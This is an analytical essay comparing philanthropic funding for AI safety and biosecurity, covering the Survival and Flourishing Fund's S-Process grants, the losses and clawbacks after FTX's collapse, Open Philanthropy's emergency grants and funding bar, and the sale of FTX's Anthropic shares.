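The S-Process is quite different from a vote. Suppose one recommender thinks a biosecurity project is the best use of the next $100,000 and the other 11 would give it nothing. A majority would reject the project, but the S-Process can fund it from the money delegated to that one recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results do not represent the group's average opinion.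 A cause with a few strong supporters should do better under these rules than under a vote.

Even so, AI received about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million that one analyst sorted by cause, or 86%. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, or 7.5%. The rest went to other areas, including forecasting, fertility and longevity. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding was about 11 to 1, similar to that of the Future Fund's regrantors three years earlier.

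The analyst looked briefly at the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes, judging only by its work in the previous two years. The minimum for a cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly or entirely on it. The maximum added the full grant of every other organisation that did some work on it. The published figure is the midpoint.

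| | Minimum | Midpoint | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $29.4 million | $30.6 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.6 million | $2.9 million |

The balance was between 10 to 1, in the combination least favourable to AI, and 14 to 1, in the most favourable, so doubtful cases make little difference. The choice of two years may matter more in comparisons with older rounds, because the analyst had seen many earlier grantees turn towards AI in the previous year or two. This method counts such an organisation as AI even if it first won support for something else.

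The biosecurity minimum equals the sum of two grants: $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and $754,000 for SecureBio, the charity that also receives SecureDNA's money. Almost all of biosecurity's share therefore went to one charity.

### How one donor's preferences still affect the result

Tallinn's concern about AI is long-standing. More than a year before the Future Fund launched, Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, described him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat. Tallinn's fortune is separate from the one behind Good Ventures, so his emphasis on AI is some evidence that another wealthy donor would have made a similar choice. That emphasis also makes his panels a less independent test, because he influences them at several points.

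Tallinn's influence begins before the recommenders see an application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applicants need an advance payment called a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration. "Speculators", chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund, award these grants and take Tallinn's stated priorities into account. More than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had received one. Funders also help draw up the list of potential recommenders.

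In 2025 half of the recommenders sat on one of two special tracks, both of which the fund defines in terms of AI. The Freedom Track is for uses of AI that strengthen human freedom, and the Fairness Track is for uses that help the disempowered. Recommenders on these tracks could support other work, but they were unlikely to specialise in biosecurity.

According to the grant list, the six Main Track recommenders directed $15.0 million and gave about 15% of it to SecureDNA and SecureBio. The three Freedom Track recommenders directed $14.0 million and gave the two organisations less than 1%. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct only $2 million to $4 million. If the entire round had followed the Main Track's proportions, SecureDNA and SecureBio would have received about $5 million, more than twice as much as they did. Tallinn's ratings of the recommenders helped determine how much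 each track directed, so the ratings could shift money between causes even if he never compared AI with biosecurity.

The tracks' results also depended on who the recommenders were. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three Main Track recommenders, none of whom is among the four named for 2025. By a rough sorting of the 2024 grants, biosecurity received about $0.6 million and AI received $15 million. That year the Freedom Track gave biosecurity a slightly larger share of its money than the Main Track did. SecureDNA's grant rose from $128,000 in 2024 to $1.5 million in 2025 although the donor was the same, so the recommenders' judgement evidently had a large effect too.

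Matching pledges tilted the 2025 figures a little further towards AI. Tallinn offered $9.7 million of the total on condition that recipients raised money elsewhere, and the software gave applicants a boost for accepting such terms. Some of the AI money was pledged this way and might never be paid, while SecureDNA and SecureBio received no matching pledges.

Tallinn can also create a round for a single purpose. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, one such round in 2024 gave $4.1 million to work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into AI chips to enforce limits on how the chips are used. That was about seven times what biosecurity received in that year's main round. For 2026 the fund planned themed rounds of $2 million to $4 million each on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Biosecurity had no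 themed round and had to compete in the main one.

Funding looks less lopsided in a simulation of what the 2025 panel would have done with more money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the next $5 million, more than any other organisation. This was about 16%, roughly double biosecurity's share of the actual round. With an extra $15 million in total, SecureBio would have received only $950,000, while METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have gone from $220,000 to $1.21 million. The panel seems to have thought that SecureBio still needed money, but it had few other biosecurity groups to support once SecureBio had enough.

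## The view that the FTX collapse hurt biosecurity more

On this view, most of what biosecurity lost was FTX-linked money from outside the Future Fund. That money paid for drug trials, a lobbying group, election campaigns, university research and journalism, most of it in the name of pandemic prevention. AI safety seems to have had no FTX-funded lobby of similar size. The Future Fund itself had also granted more for biological risk than for AI by June 2022, about $30 million compared with about $20 million.

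### Where the money went

The money came through the Future Fund, the wider FTX Foundation, the family foundation Building a Stronger Future, and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Latona, a non-profit in the Bahamas, invested in drug and vaccine companies. Bankman-Fried also made large political donations.

| Group | Recipient | Promised or given | Paid | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
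| Research and companies | HelixNano | $10 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| | AVECRIS | $3.6 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Sherlock Biosciences | $2 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Khalil Lab, Boston University | $1.55 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| | SecureBio | $1.2 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| | Stanford University | About $5.5 million | All | All, through repayment |
| | Six life-science companies | About $71.5 million | All | Subject of a lawsuit |
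| Journalism | ProPublica | $5 million | $1.6 million | All |
| Politics | Guarding Against Pandemics | At least $35 million (alleged) | All | Future support |
| | Protect Our Future | $27 million | All | Future support |

The California ballot measure has no separate row because its $12 million of FTX-linked money passed through Guarding Against Pandemics and is already counted there.

The Future Fund's payments are the hardest to trace. In November 2022 it was unclear how much of its money had been paid out, according to a *Science* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Will FTX's Collapse Strand Scientists?* The fund would never pay about $90 million that it had promised, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by the trade magazine Financial Advisor. That is about 56% of the $160 million it had awarded by September.

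Including all of the fund's biological grants, FTX-linked money for pandemic work totals about $174 million, nearly nine times what the fund had committed to AI. But much of that money had already reached its recipients, so the total does not measure what biosecurity lost.

### Laboratories, companies and a newsroom

SecureBio has found other funding. The Future Fund's $1.2 million was for hiring key staff to work on DNA screening, early warning and protective equipment. Jaan Tallinn's 2025 grants to SecureBio and SecureDNA totaled nearly twice as much, but they came three years later, and SecureBio may well have had to delay hiring in the meantime.

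Stanford told Fortune (2023) that its gifts from FTX were "largely for pandemic-related prevention and research" and that it would return all of them. The FTX estate, which collects money for the exchange's creditors, had sued over about $5.5 million in donations to the university. Stanford could probably afford to continue the research with its own money.

ProPublica (2022) announced in December that it would return the $1.6 million it had received and end its relationship with Building a Stronger Future. It planned to continue its reporting on pandemic preparedness and biological threats with other resources. ProPublica therefore lost the whole grant, but the reporting may have suffered little because its other supporters in effect took over the cost.

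MITRE, a US research organisation, lost nothing because it never went ahead with its grant. The Future Fund had listed $485,000 for MITRE to study ways of strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. MITRE backed away months before the collapse and would not say what had worried it. It told Financial Advisor that it had asked the fund to remove the entry. The fund's public list therefore overstates, at least slightly, what biosecurity groups stood to lose.

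HelixNano, AVECRIS and Sherlock are companies and could look for ordinary investors. The Khalil Lab, which was developing a way to produce antibodies quickly, could apply for government research grants. Losing FTX funding may have been serious for them, but they had more other possible sources of money than a small charity or a lobbying group.

### Lobbyists and candidates

Guarding Against Pandemics depended heavily on Bankman-Fried. His younger brother Gabe, a former congressional aide, ran it. In 2021 Gabe told Harris, a reporter for *The American Prospect*, that he wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. The group pressed Congress for the $30 billion the Biden administration had originally sought for pandemic preparedness, but Congress approved nothing close to that.

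The group raised more than $22 million in 2021, most of it from Sam, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island* (Schwartz, 2023). The estate alleges that he directed at least $35 million to it in total, mostly from Alameda accounts that mixed in customers' money. The group also worked on local campaigns. In 2021 it backed a Denver proposal to raise the marijuana sales tax by 1.5% and spend the revenue on pandemic research, according to Voice Media Group.

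A lobby of this kind is hard to replace. Harris found that pandemic prevention had no established base of support in American politics. Several left-wing organisers wanted to put universal health care first, and the vaccine scientist Stanley Plotkin told Harris that most scientists preferred lab work to protest. A research charity that loses a donor can apply to another foundation, but few foundations want to pay for a political campaign, and the public would not replace the lost money. The Independent Institute, a critic of the group's aims, counted Guarding Against Pandemics among the organisations the collapse hurt most.

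Protect Our Future, a political committee whose stated mission was to prevent pandemics, relied on Bankman-Fried even more. The Star News Network (2022), a partisan outlet, used election filings to show that he gave $27 million of the $28.5 million the committee received that year. He gave $9 million in February, $4 million in March, $10 million in April and $4 million in June.

The last of these payments came five months before the bankruptcy, so the collapse probably had little effect on the committee's 2022 campaigns. Pandemic advocates lost the chance of similar spending in 2024 and later elections. How much they lost depends on whether Bankman-Fried would have kept giving.

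### The California ballot measure

The California campaign's loss of a private donor put a much larger sum of public money at risk. The measure would have raised the tax on personal income above $5 million by 0.75% for ten years. The state expected this to bring in between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic Detection and Prevention* (2024).

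Half the revenue would have gone to a new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention, which was to fund research including metagenomic sequencing. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. A quarter would have gone to public health programmes, and the last quarter to changes to school buildings that limit the spread of disease.

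Two donors paid for almost the whole campaign. In late 2021 and early 2022 Alameda sent $12 million to Guarding Against Pandemics, which passed the same amount on to the campaign. Open Philanthropy's political arm gave $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, had counted only $6.5 million from Open Philanthropy in July 2022, probably an incomplete figure. If voters approved the measure, it would raise between $230 and $680 in taxes for every dollar of the $22 million the two donors gave.

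The campaign for a California public health tax was in difficulty before FTX failed. Its backers said they had gathered about a million signatures by mid-2022, enough for that November's ballot. They deliberately missed the 30 June deadline and submitted the signatures a day late, which put the vote off until 2024. A political strategist told KFF Health News (*California's Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year*) that voters usually liked taxing the rich but that inflation had made them anxious about the economy.

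By late November 2023 the campaign had $78.56 left and had received no cash for 15 months, so the last gift came no later than about August 2022, roughly three months before the bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Bankman-Fried brothers stopped giving after cryptocurrency prices plunged. The price drop was evidently enough to end the donations while FTX was still in business.

Open Philanthropy's money did not come from FTX, so it could have kept the campaign going, but a spokesman said only that it was not supporting the measure for 2023 and 2024. Several medical and public health organisations endorsed the measure, but none donated. The FTX connection had also become a liability. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist at California State University, Long Beach, expected opponents to ask why a convicted criminal should decide the state's policy.

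The proponents withdrew the measure on 27 June 2024 after a compromise with Governor Gavin Newsom. The state would move an existing precision medicine research programme into its health agency and put more emphasis on pandemic preparedness. Wilkinson and Cole (2024), in *Report on Initiatives Removed Propositions*, thought this achieved much of what the proponents wanted, and that the loss of Bankman-Fried's money helped explain why they settled. But moving an existing programme is a poor substitute for at least $500 million a year in new taxes, and no donor or public body replaced that money.

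A small drop in the measure's chance of passing could have mattered more than all the direct grants. If the loss of FTX's money made the measure five percentage points less likely to pass, the expected loss over ten years would be between $250 million and $750 million, half of which would have gone to the new institute. Even the lower figure is more than the $174 million that FTX-linked sources gave or promised to pandemic work.

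However, the five points are a guess, and the campaign might have failed anyway. In 2022, California voters rejected a tax on incomes above $2 million that would have funded electric vehicles. Tax revenue is also not philanthropy, so losing it would not show up in the balance between AI safety and biosecurity funding, however much it mattered for pandemic prevention.

### The lawsuit over Latona's investments

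On 19 July 2023 the FTX estate sued to recover about $71.5 million from the FTX Foundation, Latona and several life-science companies. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* dates the investments to February through October 2022. Bankman-Fried created Latona in May 2022 and hired Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former colleague, to lead it.

Most of the money went to Platform Life Sciences, a Canadian company that ran the TOGETHER trial, which tested existing drugs against COVID-19. *TOGETHER Files 2 extra*, a critical blog post based on court papers, put Platform's share at $53.25 million and the combined share of five smaller companies at $17.75 million. One of the five was GreenLight Biosciences, a vaccine developer that received $5.5 million.

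The estate's lawyers called Latona a sham non-profit and alleged that it made investments without proper checks and often paid too much. They also alleged, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Seeks to Recover $71M From Its Philanthropic and Life Science Arms*, that Bankman-Fried used talk of pandemic prevention as cover for buying goodwill and political influence. Latona and Rheingans-Yoo denied all the allegations.

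The suit also named Nick Beckstead, who had led the Future Fund, over a $3.25 million donation to Platform. The lawyers did not allege that Beckstead or Rheingans-Yoo knew about the fraud at FTX. They had a legal reason to describe the investments as bad, because a company that gives fair value for a payment has a defence against returning it.

By late 2023 Latona, Rheingans-Yoo, Beckstead and the five smaller companies had reached a tentative agreement with the estate. Latona would hand over its shares, a convertible note and its rights to future royalties, and the estate would drop its other claims. The companies would keep the cash, so their research would not directly lose funding. But any profits would go to FTX's creditors, and Latona could not reinvest them in new projects. The agreement depended partly on the estate recognising Rheingans-Yoo's claim to $993,611 in unpaid salary and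 bonus, which the estate disputed.

Platform did not join the agreement and asked the court to dismiss the case against it. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware refused on 20 December in *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences, Inc* (2023). According to ABI's summary, *Alameda Rsch. Ltd. v. Platform Life Scis. Inc*, the estate had presented enough evidence of the company's American contacts for a US court to hear the case. The judge ruled only on jurisdiction and did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether Platform had to repay anything.

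Platform had already shrunk. Of 12 senior people listed on its website between November 2022 and August 2023, only two were still listed in November 2023, although three others apparently still worked for the company. A trial of GreenLight's COVID-19 vaccine in Rwanda never began. The blog found no new source of money for Platform after Latona, though $53.25 million would have lasted a long time at the company's early spending rate of about $800,000 a quarter.

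The dispute over Rheingans-Yoo's pay may bring some money back to pandemic work. In January 2026 Judge Karen Owens ruled that he could send $650,000 of his bonus to 1Day Sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). The Future Fund had listed the group for $350,000 of pandemic preparedness work. Owens found that the trust recovering money for creditors had no credible basis for opposing the donation. The trust also faced sanctions, according to Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026). It filed a notice of appeal two days after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

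### How secure the money was

The case that biosecurity lost more assumes that Bankman-Fried would have kept funding it. The estate's complaint contains some evidence against that. It quotes an internal document in which he wrote, "For PR and political reasons it's really important to do bio things", according to CryptoSlate's *Bankrupt FTX sues Sam Bankman-Fried for $71M to recover ‘political capital’ payments*.

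If those were his main reasons, the funding depended on the political value of pandemic work, which was probably falling in 2022 as voters turned from COVID-19 to inflation. A donor who had chosen biosecurity because it did the most good per dollar would have had no reason to stop funding it when the public lost interest.

The quotation is weaker evidence than it appears. The estate's lawyers chose it to support their claim that Bankman-Fried had acted for personal benefit. Donors often have mixed motives, and in 2021 he gave Harris a more considered argument. He said few people had yet made pandemic preparedness part of their political identity, so Congress might fund it as a technical matter before it became divisive. A wish for influence could also have made the funding steadier, since a cryptocurrency exchange would want political allies in Washington every year.

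The document is also less relevant to the Future Fund than to the political spending and Latona. The fund's staff chose their own projects and did not always agree with Latona. According to the complaint, Beckstead had called one of the investments "unattractive" before it went ahead on Rheingans-Yoo's recommendation. FTX's political money was probably its least secure funding, since the California payments stopped while the exchange was still operating.

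### A narrow and a broad estimate

How much biosecurity lost depends on how "biosecurity" and "loss" are defined. The narrow estimate below covers only Future Fund awards and excludes HelixNano's COVID-19 vaccine. It applies the overall unpaid rate of 56% to the remaining $20 million of biological grants. The broad estimate includes HelixNano and all other FTX-linked pandemic money that recipients lost, might have had to repay or could have expected in the following year.

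| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Future Fund awards | $11 million | $17 million |
| ProPublica | – | $5 million |
| Stanford | – | $5.5 million |
| Platform Life Sciences, if it had to repay everything | – | $53 million |
| One more year of political spending | – | $31 million |
| Total | $11 million | About $112 million |

The figure for political funding includes the alleged $35 million for Guarding Against Pandemics and the $27 million for Protect Our Future, spread over 2021 and 2022. The five smaller Latona companies are excluded because they would keep their cash under the tentative agreement.

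By the same method, AI safety lost about $11 million in unpaid Future Fund awards. Biosecurity lost about the same amount on the narrow definition and about ten times as much on the broad one.

The narrow figure could be too low or too high. The fund may have left a larger share of its biological grants unpaid than of its AI safety grants, because the biological grants were larger on average and large grants are more likely to be paid in instalments. This would raise biosecurity's loss. However, leaving out Sherlock's diagnostic tests and AVECRIS's vaccine platform as well would reduce that loss to about $8 million, less than AI safety lost.

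Excluding those two would probably be too strict. Cheap, adaptable tests and vaccines fit Andrew Snyder-Beattie's plan against engineered pandemics, even if they would also help in a natural one. Much of what the California measure was meant to fund, including sequencing and safer school buildings, also fits the plan. Trials of existing drugs against COVID-19 are much harder to justify as work on engineered pandemics.

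Platform's possible repayment and another year of political spending make up three-quarters of the broad estimate. The repayment depends on a court's decision and mostly concerns COVID-19 treatments. The political spending depends on Bankman-Fried continuing to fund election campaigns after his California payments had stopped. Without these two items, biosecurity's loss is about $27 million, roughly two and a half times AI safety's.

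Even that comparison slightly favours the view, because it includes biosecurity money from throughout Bankman-Fried's network but only Future Fund money for AI. FTX and Alameda also invested about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic kept the cash, so the investment doesn't add to AI safety's immediate loss. But if Latona's investments in drug companies count as support for biosecurity, there is some reason to count the Anthropic investment, which was about seven times as large, as support for AI safety.

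## The view that the collapse left the balance much as it was

The collapse of FTX may have changed the balance of funding between AI safety and biosecurity very little, if the two fields lost similar amounts and the main source of emergency funding favoured neither. AI safety groups, like biosecurity groups, lost promised grants, and some had to return money they had already received. Open Philanthropy, the main source of emergency funding, then invited grantees in both fields to apply and said it would hold them to the same standard.

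AI's losses were probably larger than the $11 million estimated from the Future Fund's June 2022 figures. The New York Times found that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* (2022). Anthropic accounted for $500 million, which leaves a little over $30 million for the others. If 56% of that went unpaid, as with the Future Fund's awards overall, these organisations lost about $17 million. The Future Fund's unpaid biological awards, including HelixNano's, also come to about $17 million. The comparison is rough, because some of the "AI-related" organisations may not have worked on safety, and the biological figure leaves out any awards after June.

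### Individuals, universities and organisations

Many of the Future Fund's regrants went to independent AI safety researchers, who had no employer to keep paying them. Elizabeth's *FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite* describes how the collapse affected one freelancer, who had received a small regrant of $33,000 in summer 2022, mainly to find and train research analysts. She had spent about 80% of it by November. She stopped the project at once, which was fairly easy because she had savings and other clients. Another grantee she knew had quit a job and moved abroad, and then had to pay to move home.

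Returning a grant could also leave an individual worse off than before receiving it. A commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned that a self-employed American might owe tax on the grant for 2022 and get no matching relief for repaying it in a later year.

The collapse hurt students as well as established researchers at universities. Korbinian Kettnaker left a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge after his FTX funding fell through, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). At least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects received over $13 million in total (ABI, 2023). Those figures cover all the subjects the Future Fund supported, including biosecurity, so only part of the money was for AI.

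Organisations had larger sums at stake, but some could absorb the loss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the full amount aside. It had spent little of the grant, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC's research therefore probably suffered little, although the donors who filled the gap had less to give to others.

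The FTX estate also investigated payments to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. In October 2023 it asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to obtain information about them. The estate said in its motion that the payments totaled at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The request does not establish that the center had to repay any of the money.

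Lightcone Infrastructure was in a worse position than ARC because it had already spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million from FTX. The money had mostly supported shared offices and two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss AI safety research. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, offered the estate a settlement of about $700,000 from Lightcone's roughly $900,000 in assets and cash reserves. The estate rejected it without a counter-offer and later sued. According to Habryka, the suit also sought a $1 million property deposit that FTX had paid and Lightcone had never owned. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter.

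Adding ARC's repayment to the estimated $17 million of unpaid awards brings AI's loss to about $18 million. If the Center for AI Safety and Lightcone had to return everything the Future Fund had paid them, the loss would be about $29 million. Biosecurity's comparable loss was about $27 million, leaving out Platform Life Sciences and political spending. The $29 million figure makes the losses look more equal than they were, because the biosecurity figure does not assume similar repayments by groups such as SecureBio. But even if AI lost only $18 million, biosecurity's loss was about one and a half times as large, well below the earlier estimate of two and a half times.

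### How a clawback worked

A bankrupt company's estate can sometimes recover money that the company paid out before it failed, and share it among creditors. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel set out the rules within days of FTX's bankruptcy, in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). For a grantee, the process worked roughly as follows:

1. **The estate checked the date of the payment.** It could bring a "preference claim" for money that left FTX in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, from about 11 August 2022. This rule stops a failing company from favouring some recipients over its other creditors at the last moment.
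2. **For older payments, it needed a different claim.** A "fraudulent conveyance" claim could reach back two years. The estate had to argue that FTX had moved assets out to frustrate its creditors, which is harder to prove. A grantee could face such a claim without having known of any wrongdoing.
3. **The estate asked for the money.** The grantee could then offer a defence, negotiate or fight the claim in court.
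4. **The two sides settled, or a court decided.** A settlement could require the grantee to repay everything or only part of the grant.
5. **The time for new claims ran out.** The estate had until November 2024 to sue. After that, American grantees were generally safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A commenter with a grant in New Zealand noted that the limit there was six years.

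A charity that had spent its grant on salaries might still have to repay the estate out of other people's donations. *Clawbacks probably don't spend FTX grantee money* therefore advised recipients to hold on to what they had. Following this advice could halt a project even if FTX had paid its grant in full.

Grantees still waiting for payment might become creditors if they had a binding agreement with FTX. But they would be unsecured creditors, with no particular asset set aside to pay them, and in November 2022 nobody knew whether anything would be left for them.

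Charities were also in a weaker legal position than companies FTX had invested in, because the companies could argue that they had given fair value for the money. One commenter on the counsel's post pointed out that a grantee's research might benefit the public but did nothing to restore FTX's finances, which was the court's concern. Most AI safety grantees were charities or individuals, so they were less able to use this defence than the drug companies Latona had backed.

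The estate chose its targets by size rather than by cause. FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations. They pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth, according to the *FTX Examiner Report*. By the time of the report, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Its targets also included biosecurity money, such as the gifts to Stanford and the grant that ProPublica agreed to return in November 2023.

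The estate pursued the largest donations first, which probably hurt biosecurity somewhat more than AI safety. The Future Fund's biological grants were larger on average, so more of the AI grants were small enough for the estate to leave alone. But the cutoff was not very high, since many people with grants below $50,000 received letters asking for money. The estate never sued Elizabeth. After the deadline passed, she tried to return the unspent part of her grant anyway, and when the estate did not reply, she planned to give it to Feeding America, a hunger charity.

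The $70 million made little difference to FTX's customers. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reports that the estate owed them around $11 billion and had recovered as much as $16.3 billion. Charities had supplied less than half a percent of the amount recovered. ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider returning its grant if customers unexpectedly got all their money back, but it returned the grant anyway. Elizabeth thought customers were still worse off, because the estate valued their cryptocurrency at its price on the day of the bankruptcy and bitcoin had since risen about sixfold.

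### Effective Ventures and other settlements

A grantee could protect the groups it had funded by repaying the FTX estate from its own funds, as GiveWell did. In May 2022 GiveWell passed $1.5 million of FTX money, received through another charity, to the global health charities it recommends. The estate later proposed that GiveWell and the other charity each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024 out of its unrestricted funds, and the global health charities kept their grants.

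A much larger settlement involved Effective Ventures, two linked charities in the United States and Britain. They hosted many of the effective altruism movement's projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of these projects, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, supported both AI safety and biosecurity.

In late 2023 the two charities announced that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The American charity paid about $22.5 million and the British one about $4.2 million. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million more that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on *Habryka's quick takes* thought those older payments would have been easier to defend, partly because it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent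 in 2018.

Most of the American charity's FTX money was meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, was due $2.5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate more, were due about $750,000 each. Little of this money was specifically for AI safety or biosecurity, so it is hard to say which cause lost more from the repayment. The size of the repayment still matters, because $26.8 million is more than AI safety groups are estimated to have lost in unpaid awards.

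Effective Ventures said that its projects would not have to find extra money for the settlement. The payment came from FTX's original money and from funds whose donor had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. That is plausible, since Open Philanthropy was one of the British charity's main sources of income, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*. If Habryka was right, the settlement used money that could otherwise have gone to either cause.

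Open Philanthropy did not help every grantee in this way. Habryka asked it for money to return to FTX's creditors, and it declined.

### Open Philanthropy's pause and emergency grants

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, including in AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to meet a higher bar. In January 2023 it announced that the pause had ended about a month earlier, so the pause lasted roughly six weeks.

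During the pause, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in the same three areas. People could apply if FTX had never paid them, if they wanted to set their FTX money aside for creditors, or if the collapse had otherwise affected them. Staff said they would use the same standard as for other longtermist grants, while taking account of the value of stability. They warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail, and they did not expect to guarantee grantees against clawbacks.

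No public figures divide these emergency grants by cause. Five months after the announcement, a reader asked how many grants the programme had made and how much they were worth, and got no answer. Open Philanthropy reports spending $753,162 to help people who had lost Future Fund money change careers, which it classes as community building. It lists grants to organisations separately, mixed in with its other grants. The total therefore covers only part of the programme and doesn't show whether AI or biosecurity received more.

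Ajeya Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. Cotra later ran technical AI safety grantmaking, which suggests that AI safety received a good deal of this help. There is no similar count for biosecurity. The rescue was also poorly suited to replacing much of what biosecurity had lost, because it was mainly for Future Fund grantees, and most of the money for pandemic lobbying, election campaigns and drug trials had come from elsewhere in Bankman-Fried's network. Groups funded from those other sources had no reason to apply, so equal treatment of applicants could not help them.

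### One funding bar for both causes

Open Philanthropy based its new funding bar on a ranking of past grants that put AI, biosecurity and community building in a single list. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained that the leader of each team ranked that team's grants and that he then merged the rankings, mostly deferring to the leaders but also using his own judgement. Merging was the step that could affect the balance between AI and biosecurity, because it required comparing grants from different teams.

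Staff divided the merged list into tiers and agreed to fund everything in the top four. They would fund fifth-tier grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grant dollars from the previous 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have met the new bar.

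Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay level or rise despite the higher bar for grants, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. Reasons for the higher bar included FTX's collapse, a fall in the share price of Meta (formerly Facebook) and an increase in people seeking grants. Staff calculated how much they could spend each year for the money to last 20 to 50 years. With a real return of 5% a year, spending about 8% of the starting capital annually would use it up in about 20 years, and spending about 5.5% would make it last about 50. On this basis, spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate.

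Using the same bar for AI and biosecurity does not guarantee that both lose the same share of their grants. Suppose that each cause had $50 million of past grants, and that 55% of the combined total met the new bar. These invented figures show three ways that could happen:

| Share of past grants that meet the new bar | AI safety | Biosecurity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of both | $27.5 million | $27.5 million | 1 to 1 |
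| 70% of AI, 40% of biosecurity | $35 million | $20 million | 1.75 to 1 |
| 40% of AI, 70% of biosecurity | $20 million | $35 million | 0.57 to 1 |

All three rows fit what Open Philanthropy made public. Readers asked for the full ranking, and the leaders of several organisations, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, said they would be happy to have their tiers published. Others worried that people would treat a grant's tier as a judgement of the whole organisation. Without the ranking, outsiders can see that Open Philanthropy compared the two causes on the same scale, but not which one came out ahead. The common scale is good evidence that nobody set out to protect AI at biosecurity's expense, but weaker evidence that the balance stayed the same, particularly since Karnofsky, who merged the lists, had long argued that AI deserved more attention.

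### The Anthropic shares

FTX's stake in Anthropic is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that both causes suffered alike. Anthropic was the largest recipient of FTX's AI money, and it kept all of the $500 million that FTX had paid for about 8% of the company. Some people feared at first that the bankruptcy would force AI organisations, possibly including Anthropic, to return what they had received, but the estate sold the shares instead.

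Anthropic received its cash when FTX bought the shares. When the estate later sold them, the buyers paid the estate, so Anthropic neither gained nor lost money and could go on paying staff and training models as before. By contrast, a researcher whose donor stops paying their salary has to find another funder or stop work.

The estate also had little reason to try to undo the investment and recover the original money, because the AI boom had made the shares worth far more. The estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake, 29.5 million shares, for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. That is about $30 a share, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. At the same price, the remaining third was worth roughly $440 million. Judge John Dorsey had approved the plan to sell in February 2024, and the estate intended the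 proceeds for creditors, according to Unchained (2024).

A change of owners could still have mattered for AI safety if it had affected how Anthropic behaved. Soon after the collapse, readers of *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* wondered whether a buyer might gain a seat on the board. The shares eventually went to 24 buyers, including the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds run by Fidelity. One Abu Dhabi company bought more than half of the shares on sale, but these amounted to only about 3% of Anthropic.

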